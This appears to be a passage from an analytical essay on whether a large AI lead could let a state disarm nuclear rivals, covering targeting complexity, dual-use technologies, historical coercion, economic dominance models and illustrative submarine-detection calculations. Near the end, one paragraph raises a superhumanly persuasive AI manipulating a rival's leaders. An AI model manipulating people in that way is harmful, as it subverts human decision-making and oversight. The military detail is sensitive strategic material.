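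Geist also doubts that more data would solve the attacker's problem, for two reasons that Lin sets out. The first is that some of the data may be false. To decide what to ignore, an attacker needs a theory of how its rival is deceiving it, and any evidence for that theory could be part of the deception.

The second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the computing a problem requires grows with the problem's size. A set of sensor readings is usually consistent with many arrangements of the rival's forces. Extra readings rule some of these out, but the computer also has to reconcile each new reading with all the others. Geist argues that the computing required can grow faster than anyone could supply it, which could leave an attacker unable to finish the calculation in time to use the result.

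A standard tracking problem shows how this can happen. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks twice, an hour apart. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the trucks in the first picture with those in the second, yet a computer can find the best pairing almost at once. But when the computer has to match three or more pictures and judge whether each truck's whole route makes sense, no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer in a reasonable time for large numbers of trucks.

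Lin points out two ways around this. Results of this kind apply to the worst case, and the cases in practice may be far easier. An approximate answer may also be enough, and it often takes much less computation. But approximation is less useful for a disarming strike than for hunting tanks, because an attacker facing five submarines needs to find all five. The defender would also try to create the hard cases, for instance by having identical trucks meet and separate under cover.

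Of the two halves of Geist's case, the complexity argument looks less likely to hold against much stronger AI. A very capable system might not need to solve the intractable problem, even though greater intelligence would not make it tractable. It might instead learn how particular crews tend to behave, or work out which single extra photograph would show which truck was which. Winter-Levy, who brings up Geist's claim in the interview, says, "I don't know if I would go that far."

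The argument about false data is more durable. If every reading fits two possible positions equally well, no amount of intelligence is enough to tell which is correct. According to a *New Scientist* review quoted on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for the book, Geist thinks deception can make even the smartest agent "self destructively stupid".

Good deception is also difficult. A decoy may have to resemble the real thing on camera, on radar and in its radio emissions, all at once and for months. A much more capable observer would catch mistakes that today's analysts miss, and a defender whose own AI was years behind might not know which mistakes it was making. Geist's argument is therefore more convincing when rivals have roughly equal ability than when the gap is as large as the one Pimpale has in mind.

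### Technologies that help both sides

Fetter and Sankaran look beyond AI at five technologies that could affect nuclear forces over the next 10 to 20 years. Two of these are hypersonic gliders and quantum sensors. The gliders are weapons that separate from a missile and steer through the atmosphere to their targets. The sensors use the extreme sensitivity of atoms and other tiny systems to measure things like motion and magnetic fields.

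| Technology | How it could help an attacker | How it could help a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Frequent radar images of launchers, bombers and command posts | Warning, communications and navigation that would survive the loss of many satellites |
| Hypersonic gliders | Later confirmation by radar, which in one case leaves two minutes to decide on launching instead of 14 | Retaliation that can fly beneath American long-range interceptors |
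| Machine learning | Faster searches through images and signals | Convincing fake signals, and ways to fool the attacker's software |
| Cyber operations | Disruption of warning systems and launch orders | Intelligence that could reassure a state that no attack is coming |
| Quantum sensing | Guidance accurate to a few metres, allowing much smaller warheads | Accurate navigation for submarines without satellite signals |

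The technologies in the table do not all help attackers and defenders equally. Fetter and Sankaran think gliders strengthen deterrence overall, while the defender's gain from cyber operations seems small compared with the attacker's. It is hardest to tell which side gains more from small satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that each additional military radar satellite would cost about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. But each can survey only about a hundredth of the area, so the cost of watching a whole country has fallen much less than the cost of a satellite.

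They conclude that in a contest between technologically advanced states, neither is likely to gain a lasting advantage in damage limitation. Someone who expects AI to be decisive could still argue that a temporary advantage might be enough, because a first strike happens only once. The conclusion also applies only to rivals that can keep up, which Russia might not be able to do in AI.

Fetter and Sankaran also treat machine learning mainly as a way to sort images, whereas Pimpale expects AI to design the satellites and interceptors as well. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 estimate that progress in deep learning was becoming too expensive to sustain, but AI has advanced greatly since then.

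### What a large AI lead could change

Believers in a large AI lead can answer much of this by appealing to speed. Pimpale agrees that building more silos, submarines and launchers would protect a threatened state in the short term, but expects the cost-exchange ratio to turn against the state. Winter-Levy also sees speed as critical, because dangerous windows of vulnerability can open if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. He still thinks the odds favour the defender, because many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Pimpale's cost argument is more persuasive for expensive things like missiles and silos than for nets and simple decoys, which cost little.

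An attacker could use a powerful AI to simulate a disarming strike millions of times instead of rehearsing it, but it would have to guess at the countermeasures its rival had kept secret, and repeating the simulation would not make those guesses more accurate. It could simulate its own missiles and the behaviour of sound in the ocean with some confidence. Simulation can replace some kinds of testing. The United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without test explosions since 1992, partly by using computer models. But scientists could check those models against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, and there are no data from earlier disarming strikes.

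An attacker might use espionage to learn what it would otherwise have to guess. Fetter and Sankaran recount how Israel learned about a secret Syrian reactor by planting spyware on the computer of an official visiting London, then bombed the reactor in 2007 after disrupting Syria's air defences. AI that was very good at breaking into networks could do this on a far larger scale. But the 2007 target was a single, immobile building in a country without nuclear weapons. A nuclear power that suspected a leak could change its patrol routes and codes, and the attacker might not find out in time.

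As AI improved, some of these constraints would weaken faster than others. Some are physical facts that AI cannot change, such as seawater blocking radar and the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range ballistic missile takes to arrive. AI might still help engineers find another way to detect a submarine or place weapons closer to their targets.

The informational constraints depend most on the size of the AI lead. They include uncertainty about what the rival has hidden, which signals are false and whether the plan would work the first time. A state far ahead in AI could reduce all of these uncertainties, but it would struggle to be sure it had eliminated them.

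The political constraints depend less on technology. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test a new system, revise their doctrine and reorganise around it than a laboratory takes to invent it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, likewise doubted that cautious government bureaucracies would be early to use machine learning in nuclear operations. Even with such a system in place, a leader would have to order the launch of hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on an untested prediction.

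A leader can reject an unproven plan in peacetime, but during a severe crisis, a leader who believes the other side is about to attack may see it as better than waiting. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would tempt a state to start a nuclear war, because the state could not test them reliably. But they think a state that had already decided to strike might use them to improve its chances.

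## Whether disarming a rival is what would make AI decisive

A state that could disarm a nuclear rival would still have to turn that ability into power over it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for "complete world domination", and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adopts his definition. Pimpale thinks a state would have such a lead if it could knock out every other state's nuclear forces at once without suffering unacceptable damage. That is true only if fear of retaliation is the main thing that stops strong states from dominating weaker ones. Even then, the ability to disarm rivals might not matter much if AI offered an easier way to dominate a rival whose nuclear forces were intact.

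### What the threat of retaliation prevents

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says that in a dispute between states without nuclear weapons, the side with the larger economy and army usually has the upper hand. Once both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, he says, the outcome depends more on which side cares more and will run the greater risk of nuclear war. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger party can win even if it cares less about the result, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

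A weak state will accept very high risks when its territory or regime is at stake, which is why America's much larger economy gives it so little leverage over Russia on such matters. North Korea is a more extreme case. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output but have not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon argues that before the nuclear age, a country that small would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it was allied with another.

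North Korea's case, however, does not isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. It first tested one in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the half-century before that, when it relied on an alliance with China and on artillery within range of Seoul. The case is better evidence that enormous wealth does not enable a country to make others obey than that nuclear weapons are the only reason they can refuse.

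The threat of retaliation also protects only what a state would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not care enough about Ukraine to risk a Russian counterstrike. If one country had AGI and its rivals' arsenals remained intact, they expect that country would start proxy wars with impunity and win them. Wars would become more common, but all-out nuclear war might not become much more likely. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

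That would be a serious loss of influence, though well short of foreign domination. Goldstein and Salib expect a far worse outcome if the leading country uses AGI to disarm the other nuclear powers, because it could then dictate terms to the rest of the world, demanding tribute or annexing large areas.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. For four years the United States faced no risk of nuclear retaliation, yet it did not gain control over Soviet policy or even prevent the Soviet bomb.

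Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), a study of how states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, describes Soviet leaders as cautious where their interests were limited. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan and dropped the request when President Truman refused. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date in March 1946 but had left by May. Stalin also pressed Turkey for control of its straits, then backed off. Germany mattered much more to him, and when the Western powers moved to create a West German state, he blockaded Berlin in 1948 and kept the blockade in place for nearly a year.

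So American coercion had limits even before the Soviet Union had a nuclear deterrent. One reason is that the Soviet Union could do great harm in a war without nuclear weapons. In March 1949 the Western powers could muster about ten divisions in Europe, while the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. American officials estimated in 1948 that the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

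The American arsenal was also small. According to Sandboxx's *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, a 1949 plan required 292 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The United States had nearly that many by June 1950, after its nuclear monopoly had ended. Planners did not expect bombing alone to win the war and assumed they would also have to raise a large army.

A state that used AI to disarm Russia or China would probably still have hundreds of warheads far more powerful than Truman's bombs, so its threats would carry more weight than his could. But the disarmed state might still have a large army and many conventional missiles. Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to China's conventional missiles.

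The record since 1949 is also mixed. One widely used list of conflicts that Avey cites has 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 between states that both lacked nuclear weapons. The raw counts are a poor measure of how well nuclear weapons deter, since nuclear states are mostly major powers with disputes in many places. But they show that a country can fight a nuclear power without being able to retaliate in kind, as China did in Korea in 1950 and Egypt and Syria did against Israel in 1973.

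Avey argues that the non-nuclear side avoids going so far that the nuclear side would find a strike worth the consequences, such as diplomatic isolation or the destruction of whatever it hoped to win. The stronger the non-nuclear side, the more danger it poses and the more careful it has to be. By this reasoning, a disarmed China would avoid threatening anything vital to the United States, but it would not necessarily obey American orders.

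Other scholars Avey reviews think nuclear superiority brings more than this. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that nuclear states facing non-nuclear opponents tend to win crises and win them quickly. Matthew Kroenig found that the side with the larger arsenal tends to win even when both have nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser disagree, arguing that nuclear weapons are good for self-defence but poor at forcing anyone to change course. If Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig are right, a state that disarmed its rival could expect to win many disputes, but that would fall far short of the world domination Bostrom describes.

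### Using the capability, or only having it

Some Americans did want to attack while the nuclear monopoly lasted. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war was widespread but clashed with a powerful American ideal of never striking first, so leaders often advocated it cryptically. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders doubted the public would tolerate such an attack and did not want the country to look like the aggressor.

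These restraints on starting a war applied much less to using the bomb once a war had begun. In September 1948 Truman approved a policy of readiness to use atomic weapons. His defence secretary recalled him saying that he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, but that nobody should doubt he would if necessary. A future president might likewise refuse to order a disarming strike in peacetime but order one during a war.

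Pimpale expects small, precise warheads to weaken this restraint. He thinks they could reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which he considers "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". He also argues that the leader would not need to attack. A state that could credibly threaten to win almost any war would have enormous bargaining power, and its rivals might give way.

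For this to work, the rival has to know about the capability. It would notice thousands of interceptors in orbit but might not notice a better way of analysing data that sensors already collect. British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles from the air, and even then some senior American officials did not want to believe that their nuclear monopoly had ended. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point contrasts that test with a superintelligent AI, which might leave no comparable trace.

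A state that had secretly learned to find submarines could therefore benefit from this ability without a war only by revealing something about it. It could perhaps show that it knew where a submarine was without explaining how. The rival would then change the way its submarines operated, or try to sabotage the leader's AI projects, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Coercion would work best if the rival could not quickly counter the threat even after learning of it, which is more plausible for a missile shield than for a new way of analyzing sensor data.

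To be credible, the threat also has to be proportionate to the demand. Few governments would believe that a rival was about to launch hundreds of warheads over a trade dispute, but many might believe it during a war over Taiwan.

Even a rival that surrendered would be hard to govern. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had overwhelming technological superiority and still lost. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes the same point about Afghanistan and Iraq. He expects people to resist an occupier more fiercely if they suspect that AI is producing its propaganda. He also doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday international disputes.

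These wars are imperfect guides, since the United States never threatened its opponents with annihilation and had limited interests at stake. Japan surrendered and accepted occupation after two atomic bombs in 1945, but it had already lost most of its navy, and the Soviet Union attacked it in the same week. AI might make an occupation easier by automating surveillance and policing. A state that could disarm its rivals could probably stop them from opposing it by force on most matters, but running their affairs would require much more.

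### Dominance with every arsenal intact

A country might instead use AI to grow so rich that its rivals no longer mattered. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the economies of industrialising countries grew faster than the rest, and describes the Trump administration as laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance".

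The argument from Forethought starts from the fact that AI could let a country turn its output directly into more labour, in the form of computers and robots. Bigger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. The essay illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. Suppose one economy starts at twice the size of another, and they initially grow by 2 and 1 per cent a year. After 40 years the larger is six times the size of the smaller, and after 49 years it is about 51 times the size. If both had grown at the same steady rate, the ratio would have stayed at two. The equation gives an infinite output in year 50, so it can describe only the period before growth runs into some limit.

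Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading together. A country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce that much, and Forethought thinks an AI boom could take the United States past half on its own.

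The more serious objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so much of its manufacturing would still happen there, and American companies would compete to sell their AI to foreign manufacturers. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading. The White House paper describes a plan to establish dominance partly by exporting technology, which would tend to spread it.

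Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when a temporary lead in AI would become permanent. One way is through a loop in which using AI more widely improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. In the simplest case the gap between leader and follower grows if

*βρ* > *λ*₁*λ*₂.

*β* is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases use. The two *λ* terms are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If both gaps close at 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. The left-hand side is 0.09 when *β* and *ρ* are both 0.3, so the leader's advantage grows, but only 0.01 when both are 0.1, so the follower catches up.

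In Sytsma's simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the model's assumptions. About 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap assumed that a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing. Sytsma drew that setting from a range that makes the assumption true in roughly five out of eight runs. The model also assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human labour and works reliably.

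Even a hundredfold economic gap would be only a tenth as large as the gap between North Korea and the two allies opposing it. Economic dominance would let a country set the terms of trade and buy influence in most of the world, but North Korea's example suggests that a poor nuclear power could still refuse demands that threatened its regime.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* replies that the leading state could wait for a nuclear rival without advanced AI to decline. The United States never defeated the Soviet Union in battle, but the cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse. This example only partly supports waiting, because Russia kept a large arsenal after the collapse and used it to limit Western involvement in Ukraine. A much richer state could also spend its wealth on sensors and interceptors, in which case economic growth would be a way to disarm the rival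 rather than an alternative to disarming it.

Cyberattacks would be faster, but Winter-Levy describes the record of using them, or economic sanctions, to coerce nuclear-armed states as "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". Weisiger notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to try. AI could make such attacks far more destructive, but one that shut down a nuclear-armed state's electricity and food supply would threaten its survival and might provoke the nuclear response the attacker wanted to avoid. The attacker would have to keep the damage below that level or hide its responsibility.

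Perry World House published Weisiger's essay in November 2025 as part of a set, much of it sceptical that AGI would produce "wonder weapons", inventions that would give one side a decisive military advantage. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape, as earlier innovations other than weapons have. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI, partly because definitions of it vary so widely.

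Weisiger develops the military argument furthest, arguing that even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose because each side in a war tries to be unpredictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, since the attacking army could have been cut off. An AI could have identified the best gamble but could not have made it safe. Opponents would also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones by using jamming and netting. These points cast some doubt on Goldstein and Salib's expectation that the leader in AI would win its proxy wars, at least against advanced armed forces.

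His argument is weaker on nuclear weapons. He finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational leader attempting a disarming strike in a world where hiding the weapons is easier than finding them, but Pimpale and others dispute that hiding would remain easier.

AI could also prevent retaliation by influencing the people who would order it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a superhumanly persuasive AI might manipulate a rival's leaders, though probably not if they had trustworthy AI advisers. Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five biggest problems. This is the most speculative of the routes that leave arsenals intact, but also the only one that would clearly remove the protection those arsenals give.

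### Two cities or twenty

How close a state must come to complete success depends on how its leaders value partial success. Theorists of mutual assured destruction and supporters of damage limitation disagree about this. To use invented numbers, suppose a president believes that a first strike has a 60 per cent chance of preventing all retaliation and a 40 per cent chance of leaving the rival able to destroy two American cities. If the president waits, there is a probability *w* that the rival will attack first and destroy twenty. Someone who considers losing two cities as unacceptable as losing twenty would compare the chances of disaster and strike only if *w* was above 40 per cent. Someone who counts cities would compare the expected losses, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 cities against 20*w*, and strike if *w* was above 4 per cent.

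In normal times *w* is presumably well below 4 per cent, so both would wait. If a crisis raised it to 20 per cent, only the second would attack. The calculation omits two reasons to wait, the people the strike would kill and the possibility that the 60 per cent estimate is wrong. The result fits Fearon's view that a premeditated first strike is unlikely and that the greater danger is a crisis in which two frightened states are each tempted to go first.

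Theorists of mutual assured destruction therefore place the threshold close to the destruction or interception of a rival's entire arsenal. Supporters of damage limitation see no single threshold, because each improvement reduces the damage a war would do. Winter-Levy explains that they also expect each improvement to make American threats to escalate more believable. In Fearon's auction, a state that expects to lose fewer cities can bid higher, so AI could shift the outcome of crises long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Kroenig's finding that states with larger arsenals win crises supports this, while Fuhrmann and Sechser's work suggests the effect would be small.

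The answer may also differ between governments. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, its author argues that a democracy would need near-certainty before attacking China, while rulers who cared less about their citizens could accept a smaller lead. Automation might make this worse, since a government whose factories ran without people would have less practical need to protect its citizens. The author worries more that such a government would take greater risks in disputes over resources than that it would deliberately start a nuclear war.

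## Can AI make ballistic missile submarines trackable?

Even a president willing to lose two cities could hardly risk missing a submarine, so an attacker has to locate almost every ballistic missile submarine at sea at the same moment. Submarines are hard to detect even from close by. As an example, *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) cites the 2009 collision in the Atlantic between a British and a French submarine, each carrying nuclear missiles. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare research since 1985, expects American, Russian and Chinese submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

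### From contact to track

Hunting a submarine involves four tasks. Detection means deciding that a sensor has picked up something other than background noise. Identification means deciding that it is a ballistic missile submarine and not a trawler, a whale or some other submarine. Localisation means working out its position precisely enough to aim a weapon. Tracking means keeping that position up to date until the attack.

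Detecting a submarine does not guarantee that a searcher can locate or follow it. Passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, usually gives only the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, a lone listener has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several places. To follow the target for long, it must also be able to move faster than the target while staying quiet. American submarines could follow Soviet ones this way in the Cold War, but Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

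A submarine's last known position also goes out of date quickly. An hour after the last contact, a submarine travelling at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres. After a day the circle covers about 181,000 square kilometres, about three-quarters of the area of the United Kingdom.

Tracking software links successive contacts into a path, but false contacts can also form plausible paths. Above a certain density of false contacts, which varies by system, a tracker can lose its real targets even with unlimited computing power. More powerful AI would not fix this unless it could also reduce the false contacts or get better data.

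A detection network can get more from weak signals by combining the raw readings of many sensors before deciding whether a submarine is there. Machine learning is well suited to this, but the sensors must send far more data than if they sent only a short report of each contact. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so in practice the sensors need cables, or buoys that a rival can find.

### What better sonar software can gain

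Sonar engineers use an equation in decibels, a scale on which every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power, to predict whether a listener will hear a submarine:

*SE* = *SL* − *TL* − *NL* + *AG* − *DT*.

*SL* is the source level, how loud the submarine is. *TL* is the transmission loss, how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor, and *NL* is the noise level of the sea. *AG* is the array gain, the benefit of combining many underwater microphones to listen in one direction. *DT* is the detection threshold, the margin by which the signal must stand out before the software reports a contact. The signal excess, *SE*, is what remains. By convention, a signal excess of zero means the software detects the submarine half the time.

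AI can improve the last two terms on the right by recognising a submarine's sound at a lower threshold and combining the microphones' signals better. It cannot change how loud the submarine or the sea is.

The gain in detection range depends on how sound spreads. If it spreads equally in all directions, the transmission loss at a distance of *R* metres is 20 log₁₀ *R* decibels, and an improvement of *G* decibels multiplies the detection range by 10^(*G*/20). An improvement of six decibels, which is a factor of four in power, therefore doubles the range.

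In a hypothetical case, the source level is 120 decibels, the noise 65, the array gain 20 and the detection threshold 5. The software can then detect the submarine at a transmission loss of up to 70 decibels, which corresponds to a range of about 3.2 kilometres. A new algorithm that lowers the threshold by six decibels extends the range to 6.3 kilometres. If the rival's next submarine is six decibels quieter, the range falls back to 3.2 kilometres.

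The real ocean is less regular. In shallow water, sound trapped between the surface and the seabed can spread more slowly, so the same six decibels might add more distance, but the seabed also absorbs and scatters sound. Off Hainan Island in the South China Sea, Stefanick reports, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. Under the simple spreading rule, 20 decibels is a tenfold difference in range. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade as shipping increases, so sonar there would have to improve at the same rate to keep its present range.

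The detection threshold also sets the balance between missed submarines and false alarms. Suppose a sensor network makes a million decisions an hour, and its threshold is strict enough that noise causes a false alarm once in a million decisions, or about once an hour. Suppose it also detects a particular faint submarine half the time. If the operators relax the threshold so that noise causes a false alarm once in 10,000 decisions, and the noise follows a bell curve, the network detects the same submarine 85 per cent of the time. But it then raises about 100 false alarms an hour, which someone has to investigate. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but operators still have to trade one against the other.

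In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, an article in *International Security*, MIT nuclear security researcher Eli Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies most often predicted to expose submarines. He concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and that the improvement would be evolutionary rather than revolutionary. In the abstract of an earlier seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he said he based this conclusion on what algorithms had achieved in the unclassified literature, but navies may have better algorithms that they keep secret.

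The published work that Stefanick reviews suggests that neural networks do best when engineers combine them with ocean physics and older signal-processing methods. They still perform worse when the signal is faint relative to the noise, which is the case that matters most for submarines. Nobody has published a thorough test of how well they perform as sea conditions change from place to place and month to month.

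Training data is another difficulty. Pfau, in *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*, lists scarce data, the work of curating and updating it, and sailors' trust in the software among the obstacles facing the US military. An attacker will have few recordings of a rival's newest submarines running at their quietest, while the rival can record its own whenever it likes. A model trained on old recordings could also become less reliable as the sea warms. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming alters the way sound travels under water.

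### How many sensors an ocean needs

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. A sensor that detects every submarine within 10 kilometres covers 314 square kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 95,000 of these sensors, or about 115,000 with enough overlap to leave no gaps. Doubling the radius to 20 kilometres would reduce the 95,000 to about 24,000 and, under the simple spreading rule, would require an improvement of six decibels. With only 1,000 sensors, the attacker would need a radius of nearly 100 kilometres, an improvement of about 20 decibels over the 10-kilometre sensor.

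The attacker Pimpale describes puts about 100,000 interceptors into orbit, and a state that could do that might also be able to build 95,000 sensors. But each sensor in mid-ocean would need power, a way to send its data and eventually a replacement. Stefanick expects any surveillance system on this scale to be highly visible and open to attack.

The attacker could move a smaller number of sensors around instead. A submarine can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it rises quickly at first and then levels off:

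*P* = 1 − e^(−*nwvt*/*A*).

Here *n* is the number of hunters, *w* the width of the strip each one searches, *v* its speed, *t* the time and *A* the area. Stefanick imagines ten American attack submarines searching three million square kilometres for five ballistic missile submarines, with two hunters assigned to each target's known patrol area. They search at 10 kilometres an hour and detect everything within 10 kilometres. After about 180 days they have a 95 per cent chance of having found any given target and a 77 per cent chance of having found all five. After 60 days the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent.

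With even a moderate improvement in sonar, such as AI doubling the detection range, the formula gives a 45 per cent chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days. However, the hunters would also have to keep following each submarine they found while looking for the others. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and any attempt to stop the hunters. In an area ten times as large, closer in size to the one American submarines use, the original 180 days would become almost five years.

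The attack submarines that would do the searching are also scarce. According to the Hoover Institution's *Submarines*, about 40 of the US Navy's 50 attack submarines should be available for deployment, but maintenance problems severely limit how many are. On Stefanick's assumptions, searching Russian and Chinese waters at the same time would occupy 20 submarines. In a war over Taiwan, the navy would also want attack submarines to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

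### Active sonar and magnetic sensors

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. As submarines have become quieter, navies have relied on it more. But the sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back. In the simplest case, doubling the range therefore requires a gain of 12 decibels, and an AI that provided 6 decibels would extend the range by only about 40 per cent.

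AI could help active sonar distinguish a submarine's echo from those of rocks and fish, and help coordinate a field of transmitters and receivers. But it cannot hide the sonar's pulse, which a submarine can usually hear from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so the crew can move away. Coatings on the submarine also absorb some of the sound. Multistatic sonar separates the receivers from the transmitter, so only the transmitter emits sound. This works well for a navy guarding its own waters, where it does not need to hide, but an intruder would reveal its presence by using it.

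A submarine's steel also distorts the earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, and ordinary sensors can detect it at about a kilometre. Some people claim that quantum sensors could detect a submarine at six kilometres, where the signal would be 216 times weaker than at one kilometre. AI could help by subtracting the natural magnetic background, but a tenfold gain in sensitivity would only slightly more than double the range. Stefanick says that a very sensitive detector would be easy to fool with decoys. Sanchez concludes that quantum sensors do not address the technical problems that currently limit detection. Aircraft can still use magnetic sensors to confirm what another sensor has found.

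### Looking down from orbit

Satellites could in principle search the ocean for submarines without any vessels in the water. A moving submarine leaves a wake of turbulence and small temperature changes, which can spread upwards and alter the pattern of waves on the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which makes images through cloud and at night, can sometimes detect the altered pattern. American and Soviet scientists studied the idea intensively from the 1970s onwards.

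A Chinese simulation that Stefanick cites found that radar could detect such a wake under suitable conditions. Detection became much less likely if the submarine was slow or deep, if the wind was strong, or if the radar's distance was large relative to its speed, as it would be on a satellite. AI could search enormous numbers of images for patterns too faint for a human analyst to see. But a ballistic missile submarine on patrol usually has no need to go fast or come near the surface, and AI cannot detect a wake that leaves no distinguishable trace on the surface.

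A laser can detect objects a little way below the sea surface by timing the reflected light. Clouds block the light, and they cover between half and nearly four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at about 7,000 metres a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide three times. At one joule a pulse, that would require a two-kilowatt laser, compared with about ten kilowatts for the least powerful laser weapons.

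The satellite would also cover little of the ocean. If each pulse lights up a spot 10 metres across, it covers about 6,000 square kilometres a day. Viewing 30 million square kilometres once a day would take about 5,000 such satellites, even if the sky were always clear and they never passed over land. Between daily views, a submarine could move more than 200 kilometres away. AI could help distinguish a submarine from other objects of the same size, but it could not recover light that clouds or deep water had scattered.

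Sanchez thinks the satellite methods would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. If he is right, cheaper satellites would not be enough for Pimpale's attacker, who would also need sensors that can detect what present ones cannot.

### Underwater drones

Drones seem to be a cheap way to follow submarines without risking a crew. AI could help drones more than it helps magnetic or laser sensors, because a drone far from home must handle currents, fishing nets and the seabed, and choose on its own which sound to follow. The Pentagon's research agency sponsored an early drone called SHARK. According to CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, it uses active sonar to detect and track quiet submarines.

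Even a perfectly intelligent drone would run out of energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved fuel cell. The drone could travel 560 kilometres in a little over a day at 19 kilometres an hour, or 2,780 kilometres in 12 and a half days at about half that speed. At the slower speed, following a British submarine through a 150-day patrol would take a dozen drones in succession. The submarine could also speed up, forcing the drone following it to use energy much faster.

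One drone would have to hand over tracking to the next wherever the submarine was. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 kilometres, which he considers generous because a signal that loud would probably reveal them. Spacing them 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. Better batteries would not reduce the number much, because it depends on how far the drones can communicate quietly. A nuclear-powered drone could stay at sea far longer, but to remain hidden it would need most of the quieting equipment of a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much.

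A more practical plan would be to wait outside a port and follow a submarine when it leaves, which avoids the search. The defender can concentrate its own sensors there. An attacker could also try to attach a tracking device to the hull, but the device would have to send a signal strong enough for the attacker to receive, and the defender could detect that signal and remove the device.

### Where the submarines patrol

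The same hunting system would threaten some countries' submarines more than others. American submarines are probably the quietest in the world and can sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. They are most vulnerable in port and on the way out, where satellites can see them and a Russian attack submarine could be waiting. The United States uses escort vessels to protect them until they can dive.

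Russian submarines mostly stay in bastions, defended seas near home. Stefanick puts the combined area of the Barents, Kara and Okhotsk seas at about three million square kilometres, a tenth of the area in the coverage example. Russia's newer submarines are hard to hear. A US general said in 2021 that one class of Russian attack submarine was nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence has assessed Russia's newest ballistic missile submarines as only slightly louder than that class. However, since Finland joined NATO, the bases of Russia's Northern Fleet have been within 200 kilometres of alliance territory.

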